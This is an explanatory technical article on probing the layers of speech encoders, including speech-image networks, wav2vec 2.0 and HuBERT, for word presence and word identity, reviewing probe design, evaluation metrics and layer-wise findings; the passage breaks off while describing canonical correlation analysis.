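# Probing speech encoders for words: which layers encode word presence, and what that shows

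## Speech encoders, layers and probes

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a speech recording into vectors, which are lists of numbers that software can compare and classify. Speech recognisers and voice search use such encoders. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below. Many encoders are trained without word labels, on recordings alone or on recordings paired with photographs. Researchers want to know whether words can still be identified from the vectors, and at which layer. To find out, they usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes vectors from an already trained encoder and predicts a property of the speech, such as whether it contains the word "dog".

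### Why words are hard to find in speech

Speech has no marker of word boundaries as reliable as the spaces in written English. *The Influence of Different Prosodic Cues on Word Segmentation* describes pauses as rare and inconsistent cues to word boundaries, and *Active listening* adds that a silence can fall between two syllables of the same word. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, a classifier received only acoustic input, 0.2 seconds of spectrogram (the energy at each frequency over time) around each boundary, and reached a mean accuracy of 0.72.

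A word also sounds different each time it is spoken. *How the Probabilistic Structure of Grammatical Context Shapes Speech* draws on interviews with 40 speakers from Columbus, Ohio, who produced only 40% of their words in the dictionary form and pronounced "that" in 313 different ways. *Development in the comprehension of phonetically reduced spoken words* reports that speakers shorten and blur many words so much that listeners cannot recognise them in isolation, although adults following a conversation hardly notice.

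While a text network receives "that" as the same symbol every time, a speech encoder receives 313 different stretches of sound, with no word list to match them against and no marks showing where each one ends. If a probe can later read "that" from the encoder's vectors, some processing before the probe has grouped the variants together.

### One caption, layer by layer

*Language learning using Speech to Image retrieval* (Merkx, Frank and Ernestus, 2019) trained an encoder to match spoken captions with photographs. We can follow a three-second caption, "a brown dog runs across the sand", through this encoder.

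In the first step, which involves no learning, software cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start every 5 milliseconds, giving about 600 windows. For each window, it computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. Merkx and colleagues kept 12 coefficients and a measure of total energy, then added the rate of change of each of these 13 numbers and the rate of change of that rate, giving 39 numbers per window.

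A convolutional layer then slides small learned filters along the recording. Each filter covers six windows and moves two at a time, leaving about 300 time steps, 10 milliseconds apart. These time steps are the frames, and each has one vector per layer.

Three recurrent layers follow. A recurrent layer processes the frames in order and carries a state from one to the next, with learned gates that set how much of the old state to keep. Each of these layers runs once forwards and once backwards, and the two results together give 2,048 numbers per frame. The vector for a frame in the middle of "dog" can therefore depend on "brown" before it and "runs" after it.

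The encoder still has 300 vectors where it needs one. Combining them is called pooling. The simplest way is a plain average, while a trained encoder often uses attention, a weighted average with learned weights. In the version of Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, the weight of frame t with vector x_t is

α_t = exp(U tanh(W x_t)) / Σ_s exp(U tanh(W x_s)),

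where U and W are learned and s runs over all frames, so the weights add up to 1. The pooled vector is Σ_t α_t x_t. Merkx and colleagues gave each of the 2,048 dimensions its own set of weights. Scaled to length 1, the result is the utterance embedding, the single vector that the encoder outputs for the whole caption.

Newer encoders replace the recurrent layers with transformer layers. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) and *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also take the raw waveform as input instead of MFCCs. Seven convolutional layers reduce 16,000 samples a second to one vector about every 20 milliseconds, or some 150 frames for the caption. These vectors then pass through 12 transformer layers with 768 numbers per frame, or 24 layers with 1,024 in the larger versions. Each transformer layer computes a frame's new vector by mixing information from all frames,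 with learned rules for what to mix in. A frame's vector can therefore contain information from anywhere in the recording, not just from that frame's position in time. Neither model outputs an utterance embedding during training, so researchers who want one pool the frames themselves.

### Three kinds of training

The training objective is the quantity that a network learns to optimise, and encoders with similar layers can have very different ones.

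Speech-image models learn to match spoken captions with pictures. Merkx and colleagues used Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 photographs with five captions each, which crowd workers had read aloud. One branch of the network turns the photograph into a vector and the other branch does the same for the caption. For a caption c, its own photograph i and a wrong photograph i′, the loss is

max(0, cos(c, i′) − cos(c, i) + α),

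where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and the margin α is 0.2. If the right photograph scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the wrong one drops to 0.3. A mirror-image term compares one photograph with right and wrong captions. No word enters the formula, though a network that cannot tell "dog" from "boat" will match captions badly.

Self-supervised speech models learn from recordings alone. wav2vec 2.0 hides about 49% of the frames, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, and learns to pick out the true code for each hidden frame from among 100 distractors from the same utterance. HuBERT learns to predict a cluster label for each hidden frame. For the first round of training, Hsu and colleagues created these labels by grouping similar MFCC vectors into 100 clusters. For the next round, they made 500 clusters from the outputs of an intermediate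 layer of the network they had just trained.

The remaining kind of training is transcription, which does use text. Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT can be fine-tuned, meaning trained in a second stage, to output letters. The loss, connectionist temporal classification, scores the letter sequence without needing labels for which frame belongs to which letter. Whisper was trained from the start on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text (Pasad, 2025, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*). The output symbols of the fine-tuned models include a space or word-boundary mark, so their training includes explicit evidence of how speech divides into words. Finding words in their vectors is much less surprising than finding them in a network trained only on photographs or only on sound.

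### What a probe is

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a trained model f produces a representation f_l(x) of input x at layer l, and a separate classifier g maps that representation to a property z, such as whether a word is present.

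1. Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Run each utterance through the encoder and take the vector h from layer l, pooling first if the layer has one vector per frame.
3. Label the utterance from its transcript, with a 1 for each vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for each word it lacks.
4. Train a classifier p = sigmoid(Wh + b), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over words with label y and output p.
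5. Test on unseen utterances, then repeat with a fresh probe for every other layer.

Merkx and colleagues probed for 460 words, so for a vector of 2,048 numbers, their W has 460 rows and about 942,000 entries. Each row is a direction in the vector space, and the output for "dog" rises as h moves along the "dog" direction. When exactly one answer is correct, such as which word is being spoken in a frame, researchers replace the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the outputs add up to 1.

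Probes can be tested on new speakers as well as new sentences. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, kept 6 of 20 speakers out of the training data for their pitch probes, because a probe could otherwise memorise each voice's range. The form of the classifier also matters. Some researchers add a hidden layer, which lets the probe detect patterns that no single direction captures but also lets it compute more of the answer itself. Tanibata and colleagues tried a phoneme probe on HuBERT with and without a hidden layer and found the same best layer both ways at each of the three checkpoints they compared. Control tasks address the same concern by measuring how much a probe can memorise.

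A higher layer can score better on a word probe even though the network cannot add information about words. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Deeper layers can only rearrange the information so that a simple classifier can use it. However, the inequality applies to the full sequence of vectors in a layer. A single frame can gain information about a word as the layers combine it with neighbouring frames, and averaging over frames can preserve information in one layer that it loses in another.

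### The word-content test

Belinkov traces probing to studies of word vectors from 2015. The test for word presence comes from *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016), which used written sentences from Wikipedia. A classifier received a sentence vector joined to a word vector and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. The test paired each sentence with one word it contained and one it lacked, so guessing would score 50%.

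When Adi and colleagues drew absent words at random from the whole corpus, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually present and ignore the sentence. They therefore drew each absent word from those that were a correct answer for some other sentence. A plain average of word vectors then did remarkably well and, at 100 and 300 dimensions, beat a recurrent network that took account of word order. A very crude representation of a sentence can therefore score high on word content.

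Adi and colleagues also stated the premise behind the method. If no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vectors, then the vectors do not encode it, or not in a useful way. This premise covers only failure, so drawing a conclusion from a classifier's success requires a separate argument.

Chrupała and colleagues adapted the word-presence test to speech. Their probe had no written words as input, so they synthesised each target word as audio and used its averaged MFCCs as the word vector. Merkx and colleagues dropped the word vector and gave the probe one output for each word in a fixed vocabulary.

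### Presence, identity and boundaries

Asking whether a network finds words can mean several things, and each requires a different experiment. A word-presence probe predicts whether a word such as "dog" occurs anywhere in an utterance. Its input is a pooled vector, and its labels come from a transcript without timings. Success does not show that the encoder has located the word, or even that the sound of "dog" produced the answer, since captions containing "leash" and "fetch" also tend to mention dogs.

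Word identity is which word the speaker is saying in a particular frame or stretch of speech. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested each frame separately with a linear softmax probe that chose among 8,217 words. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, averaged the frames inside each word and measured how closely the averages tracked word labels. Both studies relied on alignments that mark where each word lies in the recording. Because the averaging uses known word boundaries, it does not test whether the network can locate them.

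Finding those boundaries is a separate task, which Pasad and colleagues approached without training a classifier. They computed how much each frame's vector differs from the next, smoothed the resulting curve and placed a word boundary at each peak. They counted a boundary as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of the true one.

Probes can detect the boundaries between phonemes, the individual speech sounds, much earlier in an encoder's training than they can identify the phonemes. Tanibata and colleagues found that after only 100 training updates, probes on the best layer detected boundaries with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68, but their score for identifying phonemes was about 0.18. The two scores have different chance levels, but further training improved boundary detection only modestly, while phoneme identification rose to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0.

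### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve

Suppose 100 test captions include 10 with the word "dog". A probe that answers "absent" every time has an accuracy of 90% and has found nothing. A better probe marks 12 captions as containing "dog" and is right about 8 of them:

| | Probe: present | Probe: absent |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" in the caption | 8 | 2 |
| no "dog" in the caption | 4 | 86 |

Suppose a word occurs in 10 of 100 captions, and a probe detects it in 8 of them but also answers "present" for 4 captions that lack it. Its accuracy is 94%, only slightly above the 90% of a probe that always answers "absent". Precision, the share of its "present" answers that are right, is 8/12 or 0.67. Recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 8/10 or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 for this probe and 0 for the one that always answers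 "absent". Accuracy is informative in the balanced test of Chrupała and colleagues, where guessing gives 50%, but misleading in the design of Merkx and colleagues, where most of the 460 words are absent from any given caption.

F1 depends on the threshold above which a probe's output counts as "present". For example, a probe might output 0.9 and 0.4 for two captions that contain the word, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for three that don't. F1 is then 0.50 with a threshold of 0.5, but 0.80 with a threshold of 0.3. Merkx and colleagues therefore plotted F1 at 20 thresholds.

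They also reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). As the threshold moves, the curve plots the share of captions with the word that the probe flags against the share of captions without the word that it flags. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen caption with the word gets a higher output than a randomly chosen caption without it. In the example, the probe orders five of the six such pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Random outputs give 0.5. Because AUC doesn't depend on how rare a word is, a probe with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms for a word that occurs in one caption in a hundred.

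### From decodable to learned, and from decodable to used

A word is decodable from a layer when a probe predicts it from that layer's vectors better than a stated baseline. Merkx and colleagues concluded from their probe's score that their encoder "learns to recognise words in the input", which requires an inference about where the information came from. The probe learned from word labels, though the encoder did not, and even untrained layers can be useful to a classifier. In a network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. Even when training clearly accounts for the score, Huo and Dunbar point out that if a network encodes phonemes well, a probe could identify "cat" from its three sounds without the network representing the word as a unit.

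Whether an encoder uses the word information that a probe can decode is a separate question. Belinkov objects that researchers train the encoder for one task and the probe for another, so a good probing score establishes only a correlation between the vectors and the word. A speech-image model could have a clear "dog" direction in its second layer that contributes nothing to its choice of photograph. To test whether the model uses that direction, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing it and checking whether the model still picks out the pictures of dogs.

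## Word-presence classifiers on speech-image networks

Experiments by Chrupała and colleagues (2017) and Merkx and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for word-presence tests on speech-image models. Both groups probed every layer, but they defined the word-prediction task differently, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

### The 2017 experiment: one question per word

Chrupała and colleagues trained one network on human speech and another on synthetic speech. The human speech came from Flickr8K, which has 40,000 captions, 183 speakers and about 46 hours of speech, according to the survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (Chrupała, 2021). The speakers read the captions aloud without seeing the photographs. The collectors ran a speech recogniser over the recordings and discarded any in which it missed more than 40% of the words, so the corpus lacks the least intelligible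 speech. For the synthetic speech, Chrupała and colleagues passed the written captions of MS COCO, a larger photograph collection, through Google's text-to-speech service. This produced 616,767 spoken captions in a single voice, with no background noise or variation in tempo.

The encoder is a recurrent highway network, which does more computation between one frame and the next than an ordinary recurrent network. Each layer updates its state twice per frame, in two "microsteps". A microstep computes a candidate state h and a gate t with values between 0 and 1, then mixes the candidate with the old state:

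s_new = t · h + (1 − t) · s_old.

Where the gate is 0.9, the layer replaces nine-tenths of the old value and keeps one-tenth. Each layer also adds its result to its input, which gives information from low layers a direct path to the top. The network only runs forwards, so in "a brown dog runs across the sand", the vector for a frame inside "dog" can depend on "brown" but not on "runs". The Flickr8K version has four recurrent layers with 1,024 numbers per frame, and the COCO version has five with 512.

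The probe predicts whether a given utterance contains a given word. Its input is the utterance's vector joined to the MFCCs of the synthesised word, averaged over time. Averaging discards the order of the sounds, so "tap" and "pat" have similar vectors, but the word's vector only has to identify which word is being tested.

The classifier has a hidden layer of 1,024 units between this input and its output. This layer is necessary because a linear classifier would only add a score for the utterance to a score for the word. It could learn that some words are common, but not that "boat" belongs with one caption and not with another.

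For each caption in the validation set, the researchers drew one word it contained and one it lacked, excluding function words such as "the". Like Adi and colleagues, they used each present word as the absent word for another caption, so learning which words are frequent doesn't help the probe. They trained the probe on 80% of the captions and tested it on the rest. With five captions per validation photograph, this gave 8,000 training and 2,000 test questions for Flickr8K, and five times as many of each for COCO.

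The word-presence classifiers were most accurate with layer 3 of 4 on Flickr8K (0.65) and layer 4 of 5 on COCO (0.79). Every layer scored above chance (0.5), and in both networks the utterance embedding scored below the best recurrent layers.

An accuracy of 0.65 on balanced questions is modest. A probe would reach it on average by answering 30 of every 100 questions correctly and guessing at random on the other 70. For an accuracy of 0.79, it would need to answer 58 correctly before guessing on the rest. The Flickr8K figure also has a standard error of about one percentage point because there were only 2,000 test questions, so small differences between neighbouring layers of that network could easily be due to chance.

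The difficulty of human speech probably explains part of the gap between 0.65 and 0.79. The COCO encoder also trained on about 19 times as many captions, and its probe on five times as many questions. The target words were synthetic in both tests, so only the Flickr8K probe had to connect a synthetic word with a human recording. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

Chrupała himself later called the word-presence test "rather simplistic", because it checks whether a word is recoverable from the utterance, not whether the network links it to a meaning. Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish detecting a word's presence in an embedding from recognising the word in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*. Scholten, Merkx and Scharenborg (2020) had tested recognition in *Learning to Recognise Words using Visually Grounded Speech* by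 retrieving photographs from single spoken words.

### The 2019 experiment: 460 words at once

Merkx and colleagues used Flickr8K only. The three recurrent layers of their encoder consist of gated recurrent units (GRUs) and, unlike those of 2017, run in both directions. The full training loss sums two terms over the pairs of captions c and photographs i in a training batch:

L = Σ [ max(0, cos(c, i′) − cos(c, i) + α) + max(0, cos(i, c′) − cos(i, c) + α) ],

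where i′ and c′ are a photograph and a caption from some other pair in the batch, and the margin α is 0.2.

Merkx and colleagues used a loss of the same form as Chrupała and colleagues, but kept only the hardest 25% of wrong pairs in each batch, meaning those with the highest cosine similarity. This choice may affect how the encoder represents words. An encoder can reject a photograph of a kitchen using very little of the caption "a brown dog runs across the sand", but it must detect "brown" to reject a photograph of a black dog on the same beach. Merkx and colleagues reported no comparison that isolates the effect on word presence. Their encoder was clearly better at retrieving photographs, placing the right one in the top ten for 37.6% of captions, against 25.3% for the 2017 network on the same corpus.

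They trained a second encoder on multilingual bottleneck (MBN) features, which come from a separate network trained to classify phoneme states (segments of individual speech sounds) in 11 languages other than English. One of that network's layers compresses 1,500 values into 30, and these 30 numbers per time step replace the 39 of the MFCC input. This change raised the share of captions whose photograph ranked in the top ten to 48.5%. Neither encoder received word labels, but the network that produces the MBN features was trained on phonetic labels, so the MFCC encoder is the cleaner test of whether words can emerge from sound and pictures alone.

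The probe is a single layer with one output for each of the 460 words. Merkx and colleagues trained it on the same captions as the encoder and tested it on captions that were new to both.

The researchers selected 460 of the 7,374 distinct words in the written captions. They kept words that occur between 50 and 1,000 times and have more than three letters, to get enough examples of each and to filter out misspellings, numerals and most function words. The selected words are mostly nouns and verbs, and they account for 87,020 of the 324,480 word occurrences in the captions, or 27%.

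The length rule also removes "dog", "man" and "boy", although such words are useful for finding a photograph. At most four of the seven words in "a brown dog runs across the sand" could be on the list. The upper frequency limit excludes the words that occurred most often in the encoder's training speech, so the experiment measures word presence for a middle band of the vocabulary and may well understate what the encoder does with the most frequent words.

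### Nearly every answer is "absent"

On average, a caption contains about two of the 460 words. Over 40,000 captions, the probe makes 40,000 × 460 = 18.4 million yes-or-no predictions, and the correct answer is "present" for at most 87,020 of them, or 0.47%. This is an upper bound because a word counts as present only once per caption, even if the speaker repeats it.

A probe that always answers "absent" would be right 99.53% of the time. One that found 40% of the words that are present, with no false alarms, would be right only 99.72% of the time. Merkx and colleagues therefore reported F1 and AUC.

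Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the ROC curve, which AUC summarizes, can mislead readers when one class is much larger than the other, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.80 might, at one threshold, flag a third of the words that are present and 5% of those that are absent. In 100 captions, that means about 73 correct detections and 2,289 false alarms, so only 3% of its "present" answers would be right.

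An AUC of 0.80 is good evidence that a layer's vectors carry information about words, but it does little to show that anyone could transcribe captions from them. AUC is adequate for comparing layers because every layer is tested on the same task. The F1 curves show the same general pattern across layers, so the ranking is less likely to be an artifact of the measure.

### Where the peak lies

The AUC scores of Merkx and colleagues rise steeply from the input and then slip back:

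| Encoder input | Input features | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Attention layer (utterance embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBN features | .57 | .80 | .86 | .85 | .82 |
| MFCCs | .54 | .68 | .80 | .75 | .75 |

The values in the first column are close to 0.5, the score for random outputs. To produce them, the researchers passed the features through the convolutional layer and one untrained GRU layer, so that the probe received a vector of the same size as in the other columns. The untrained GRU layer was evidently not enough to make words decodable, although running the whole encoder with random weights would be a stronger check.

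The MFCC encoder reaches 0.80 after two trained layers, and the MBN encoder after one. This may be because the first layer of the MFCC encoder extracts some of the phonetic information that the MBN features already contain.

Layer 2 of 3 scores best in both rows, and both stages after it score lower. According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, deeper layers encode word presence better, although the final layer does slightly worse. That wording suggests a steady rise with only a small drop at the end. With MFCCs, the score falls by 0.05 from layer 2 to layer 3, nearly half of the gain from layer 1 to layer 2.

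Later reviews have simplified the finding further. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, writes that Merkx and colleagues found word knowledge to be most prominent in the deeper layers, but leaves out the decline. Chrupała places the 2017 peak in the "middle recurrent layers", although these were the third of four and the fourth of five. In all four encoders across the two experiments, the second-to-last recurrent layer scored best. "Deep" and "middle" are both defensible labels, but a reader of either summary would not learn that the top recurrent layer was never the best.

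A third group of encoders shows broadly the same pattern. According to Räsänen, *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?* (2021), which he wrote with Khorrami, found phonemes most prominent in early layers, syllables in middle layers and words in deeper layers. This order held for both convolutional and recurrent encoders and for both real and synthetic speech, so it probably does not depend on the recurrent design of the 2017 and 2019 networks.

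### Why the final embedding scores lower

Training compares the utterance embedding directly with the photograph, yet in three of the four encoders this embedding reveals less about words than either the top recurrent layer or the layer below it. In the fourth, the MFCC encoder of 2019, it equals the top layer but stays below layer 2. Matching photographs requires only enough information to tell one scene from another, not an inventory of words. Merkx and colleagues suggest that the layers after the second may learn a more task-specific representation, and that the attention layer can be expected to specialise in mapping sound to the space that captions share with photographs.

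The suggestion is reasonable, but the pooling method also changes at the same point. Both groups averaged the frames with equal weights before probing the recurrent layers, while for the embedding they used the encoder's own output, which combines the frames with learned attention weights. The embedding is a weighted sum of the same top-layer vectors that the top-layer probe receives as a plain average, so any difference between the top-layer and embedding scores comes from the pooling.

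We can divide the decline into two parts. Layers 2 and 3 are pooled in the same way, so any loss between them must come from what the third layer does to the frames. The embedding uses the same frames as layer 3, so any further loss must come from the attention weights. In the MFCC encoder, the whole decline of 0.05 occurs between layers 2 and 3. In the MBN encoder, the third layer accounts for 0.01 and the attention weights for 0.03. Merkx and colleagues give one figure per layer and no margin of error, so the 0.01 may be noise. Even so, the two encoders lose word information at different places, and a single explanation for the late drop would have to cover both.

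Attention can lose a word by giving its frames little weight. If 30 of a caption's 300 frames belong to "brown", they make up 10% of the pooled vector in a plain average. If the attention mechanism gives each of them a tenth of the average weight, their share falls to 1%, leaving little for a probe to detect. Some information about the word may survive, because the recurrent connections carry traces of "brown" into neighbouring frames.

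Räsänen describes a 2019 experiment by Havard and colleagues in which a speech-image model trained on English gave most of its attention to nouns and rarely attended to determiners, adjectives or prepositions. Since the 460 words include many verbs as well as nouns, this kind of weighting could lower the scores of some words much more than others. Breaking the scores down by word class would test this. If attention causes the loss in the MBN encoder, nouns should score about as well at the embedding as at layer 3, and adjectives should lose the most.

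The two attention mechanisms also differ in how they weight frames. The 2017 network gives each frame one weight, so a frame with a low weight contributes little to any part of the embedding. The 2019 encoders give each frame a separate weight for each dimension, so one dimension can retain information about a word that another loses. This might be why attention removed so little word information in the 2019 encoders, though nobody has compared the two mechanisms on this test.

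The embedding scored lower even though attention could in principle have helped it. Some of the Flickr8K readers forgot to switch off the microphone, which left long stretches of noise after the caption, and Chrupała and colleagues had to cut every recording at ten seconds. If a three-second caption is followed by seven seconds of noise, 70% of the frames in a plain average contain no speech, while a learned weighting can give those frames little or no weight.

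The probe's training data may also explain part of the embedding's lower score in Merkx and colleagues' 2019 study. They trained the probe on captions the encoder had been trained on. An encoder can fit its training captions more closely than new ones, and the fit is likely to be tightest in the embedding, because the loss acts on it directly. A probe trained on those embeddings could then transfer poorly to unseen captions. This cannot be the general explanation, because Chrupała and colleagues trained and tested their probe only on validation captions, which the encoder had not learned from, and their embedding also scored lower.

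The authors' explanation and the pooling explanation are less opposed than they look, because image matching trains the attention weights, and an encoder can specialise by learning which frames to ignore. The 2019 table suggests that specialisation can also happen earlier, within the frames themselves, as it apparently did in the MFCC encoder.

Another result of the 2017 experiment fits this account. Chrupała and colleagues used regression to predict the length of each utterance from the same vectors. Layer 2 did best for COCO, and layers 3 and 4 did best for Flickr8K. The embedding did worse than these layers in both networks, and the researchers suspect that it learns to ignore superficial features that do not help to find the photograph, such as how long a sentence takes to say.

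Pooling affects probes for phonemes as well as words. Chrupała reports that when he and others probed a speech-image model for phonemes in 2020, classifiers behaved differently on single frames than on pooled vectors. A claim that a layer "encodes" a property is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also states how they combined the frames.

### What rises as word form fades

Three tests of meaning address what the upper layers might gain if they lose some information about words. Chrupała and colleagues ran two of them on the COCO network, and a related group added the third.

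Chrupała and colleagues first used SICK, a set of sentence pairs from image and video descriptions, rated by people for how closely the two sentences are related. They synthesised the sentences as speech, computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of sentences, and correlated the results with the ratings. They did the same with edit similarity, which is higher when fewer letters have to change to turn one written sentence into the other. By this measure, "a dog runs" is very similar to "a hog runs" but not to "a puppy is sprinting".

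The correlation with edit similarity rose at first and then fell. The correlation with human ratings climbed until layer 4, reaching values Räsänen reports as above 0.6, and dropped at layer 5. The drop surprised the researchers, who suspected that the top layer had adapted to the style of COCO captions. To check, they replaced SICK with captions from COCO, and the human ratings with similarities from a network trained on the written text. This time the correlation rose all the way to the top layer, which supports their suspicion.

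However, the human ratings do not isolate meaning. Sentences about related scenes tend to share words, so a vector that only listed the words present would also correlate with the ratings. The stronger evidence is that in some layers the correlation with spelling similarity falls while the correlation with human relatedness ratings is still rising.

Homonyms, words that sound the same and mean different things, allow a sharper test. Chrupała and colleagues found 34 pairs in the COCO captions, such as "sale" and "sail", in which both spellings occurred more than 20 times and neither made up 95% of the cases or more. For each pair, a logistic regression had to predict from the pooled vector which of the two words the caption contained. They measured success as relative error reduction:

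(baseline error − probe error) / baseline error,

where the baseline always picks the commoner spelling. If "sail" accounted for 80% of the cases, the baseline error would be 20%, and a probe with 5% error would score 0.75.

The probes did better with vectors from higher layers. They easily separated "sale" from "sail" and "pairs" from "pears", but could not separate "great" from "grate", "peaking" from "peeking" or "mantle" from "mantel". Misspellings are part of the reason. Almost every "peaking" in the captions was a mistake for "peeking", and almost every "mantle" for "mantel", so there was no difference in meaning to find. Misspellings also affect the word-presence labels, which come from the written captions too. One COCO caption mentions a "yellow and white birtd", which counts as lacking the word "bird" however the speech synthesiser pronounced it.

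The homonym result means that a word-presence probe's success on a high layer may come partly from the rest of the caption rather than from the word itself. The two words in a homonym pair sound the same, so a probe on the pooled vector can separate them only by the rest of the caption, for example by a mention of water near "sail". Probes separate them better towards the top of the network.

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, reversed the homonym test by testing the trained COCO network on synonyms, which mean the same but sound different. They selected 25 pairs (21 of nouns, 2 of verbs and 2 of adjectives) from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For every caption with one word of a pair, they synthesised a second version with the other word in its place. Both words then occurred in the same contexts,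 so a classifier could distinguish them only by sound.

The classifiers made few errors on all five recurrent layers, but their error rate was relatively high on the utterance embedding. A word's form is thus much harder to recover after attention pooling. Alishahi and colleagues conclude that the attention layer filters out much of the phonological form and focuses on meaning, which is what image matching rewards, since "sofa" and "couch" can describe the same photograph.

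They found a similar course for single speech sounds in a test without any trained classifier. The network received three syllables such as "be", "me" and "my", and the question was whether the vector for "my" lay closer to "me", with which it shares its consonant, than to "be". Over 34,288 such triples, the vectors gave the right answer this often:

| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | .72 |
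| Convolutional layer | .73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | .83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | .84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | .80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | .77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | .75 |
| Utterance embedding | .67 |

Speech sounds are easiest to identify from layers 1 and 2. In the same network, word presence peaked at layer 4, as one would expect if the encoder builds words out of smaller units. Speech sounds are harder to identify from the embedding than from the MFCCs the network takes as input. The top recurrent layer still does a little better than the MFCCs, and Alishahi and colleagues call the amount of phonological information left there perhaps their most surprising result. The connections that add each layer's input to its output may be one reason for it.

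The synonym test also shows how little a word-presence score can reveal about a word's form. Suppose a probe for "sofa" ranks every "sofa" caption above every "couch" caption at the top recurrent layer, but ranks them no better than chance in the embedding. If 1% of the captions without "sofa" contain "couch", the AUC for "sofa" falls by only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, because almost all the captions without "sofa" also lack "couch" and describe no such furniture. An embedding could therefore lose the distinction between the two words completely and keep almost the same score. The probe for "sofa" would then respond to a piece of furniture that the speaker may have called something else.

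## Layer-by-layer measurements in self-supervised speech transformers

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn without the photographs that give a speech-image model a reason to tell words apart. Researchers have still found word information in these networks, using several different measures. The measures mostly agree on which layers of a network hold this information best, but they disagree about how far one network is ahead of another.

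### Predicting hidden frames

At each hidden frame, both networks compare an output o with a set of candidate targets. After a learned projection, the loss used by Baevski and colleagues has the same form as the one used by Hsu and colleagues:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(o, e⁺)/0.1) / Σ_e exp(cos(o, e)/0.1) ],

where e⁺ is the correct target and e runs over all candidates. Dividing by 0.1 sharpens the comparison. If one candidate's cosine similarity is 0.3 higher than another's, it gets e³ or about 20 times the weight.

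The networks get their training targets from different places. wav2vec 2.0 uses the output of its convolutional layers, below the first transformer layer, so its targets stay close to the sound. In its second round of training, the 12-layer HuBERT predicts clusters taken from the sixth transformer layer of the first-round network. For the 24-layer version, Hsu and colleagues took the clusters from the ninth layer of the finished 12-layer network.

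Each target covers a single frame, but the average hidden span in wav2vec 2.0 is about as long as a short word. If a span covers "runs" in "a brown dog runs across the sand", the neighbouring sounds reveal little of it, and a network will predict the missing frames better if it has learned which words tend to follow "dog". Hsu and colleagues argue on these grounds that HuBERT has to learn long-range patterns of language as well as sounds. It is therefore plausible that these networks encode word information, but measurements are needed to establish whether they do.

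### From whole utterances to word segments

Pasad and colleagues tested ten networks for word identity rather than word presence, averaging the frames within each word. The words came from audiobook recordings in the LibriSpeech corpus. A forced aligner, software that matches a transcript to a recording, supplied their start and end times. The networks always received the whole utterance.

A segment vector for "dog" excludes the frames of words that hint at it, such as "leash". It can still contain information from those words because the transformer layers mix information across frames.

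The same mixing complicates any comparison of layers. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) pointed out that it can lower a segment's score as well as raise it. The score falls when information about a word moves to frames outside the word's segment, which they call "de-localization". A lower score in the top layers therefore doesn't prove that the network has discarded that information.

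### Canonical correlation analysis

Pasad and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) rather than training a classifier to name the word. CCA measures how closely two sets of vectors correspond after a linear map of each. Here, one set contains the averaged segment vectors x, and the other contains one-hot word labels y. With a vocabulary of 500 words, each y is a list of 500 numbers with a 1 at the position of the spoken word and 0 everywhere else.

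1. Choose a direction a in the network's vector space and a list b of 500 numbers, one per word. The product aᵀx gives each segment a score, and bᵀy gives it the number that b assigns to its word.
2. Find the a and b for which these two values correlate most strongly across all segments:

   ρ₁ = max over a, b of aᵀC_xy b / √(aᵀC_xx a · bᵀC_yy b),

   where C_xx and C_yy are the covariance matrices of the two sets and C_xy is the covariance between them.
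3. Find further pairs of a and b in the same way, requiring each new score to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives up to 500 correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.
4. Combine the correlations into one number between 0 and 1.

A singular value decomposition (a standard matrix factorisation) of C_xx^(−1/2) C_xy C_yy^(−1/2) gives all the correlations at once, without iterative training. Adding small constants to the diagonals of C_xx and C_yy keeps the inverses stable.

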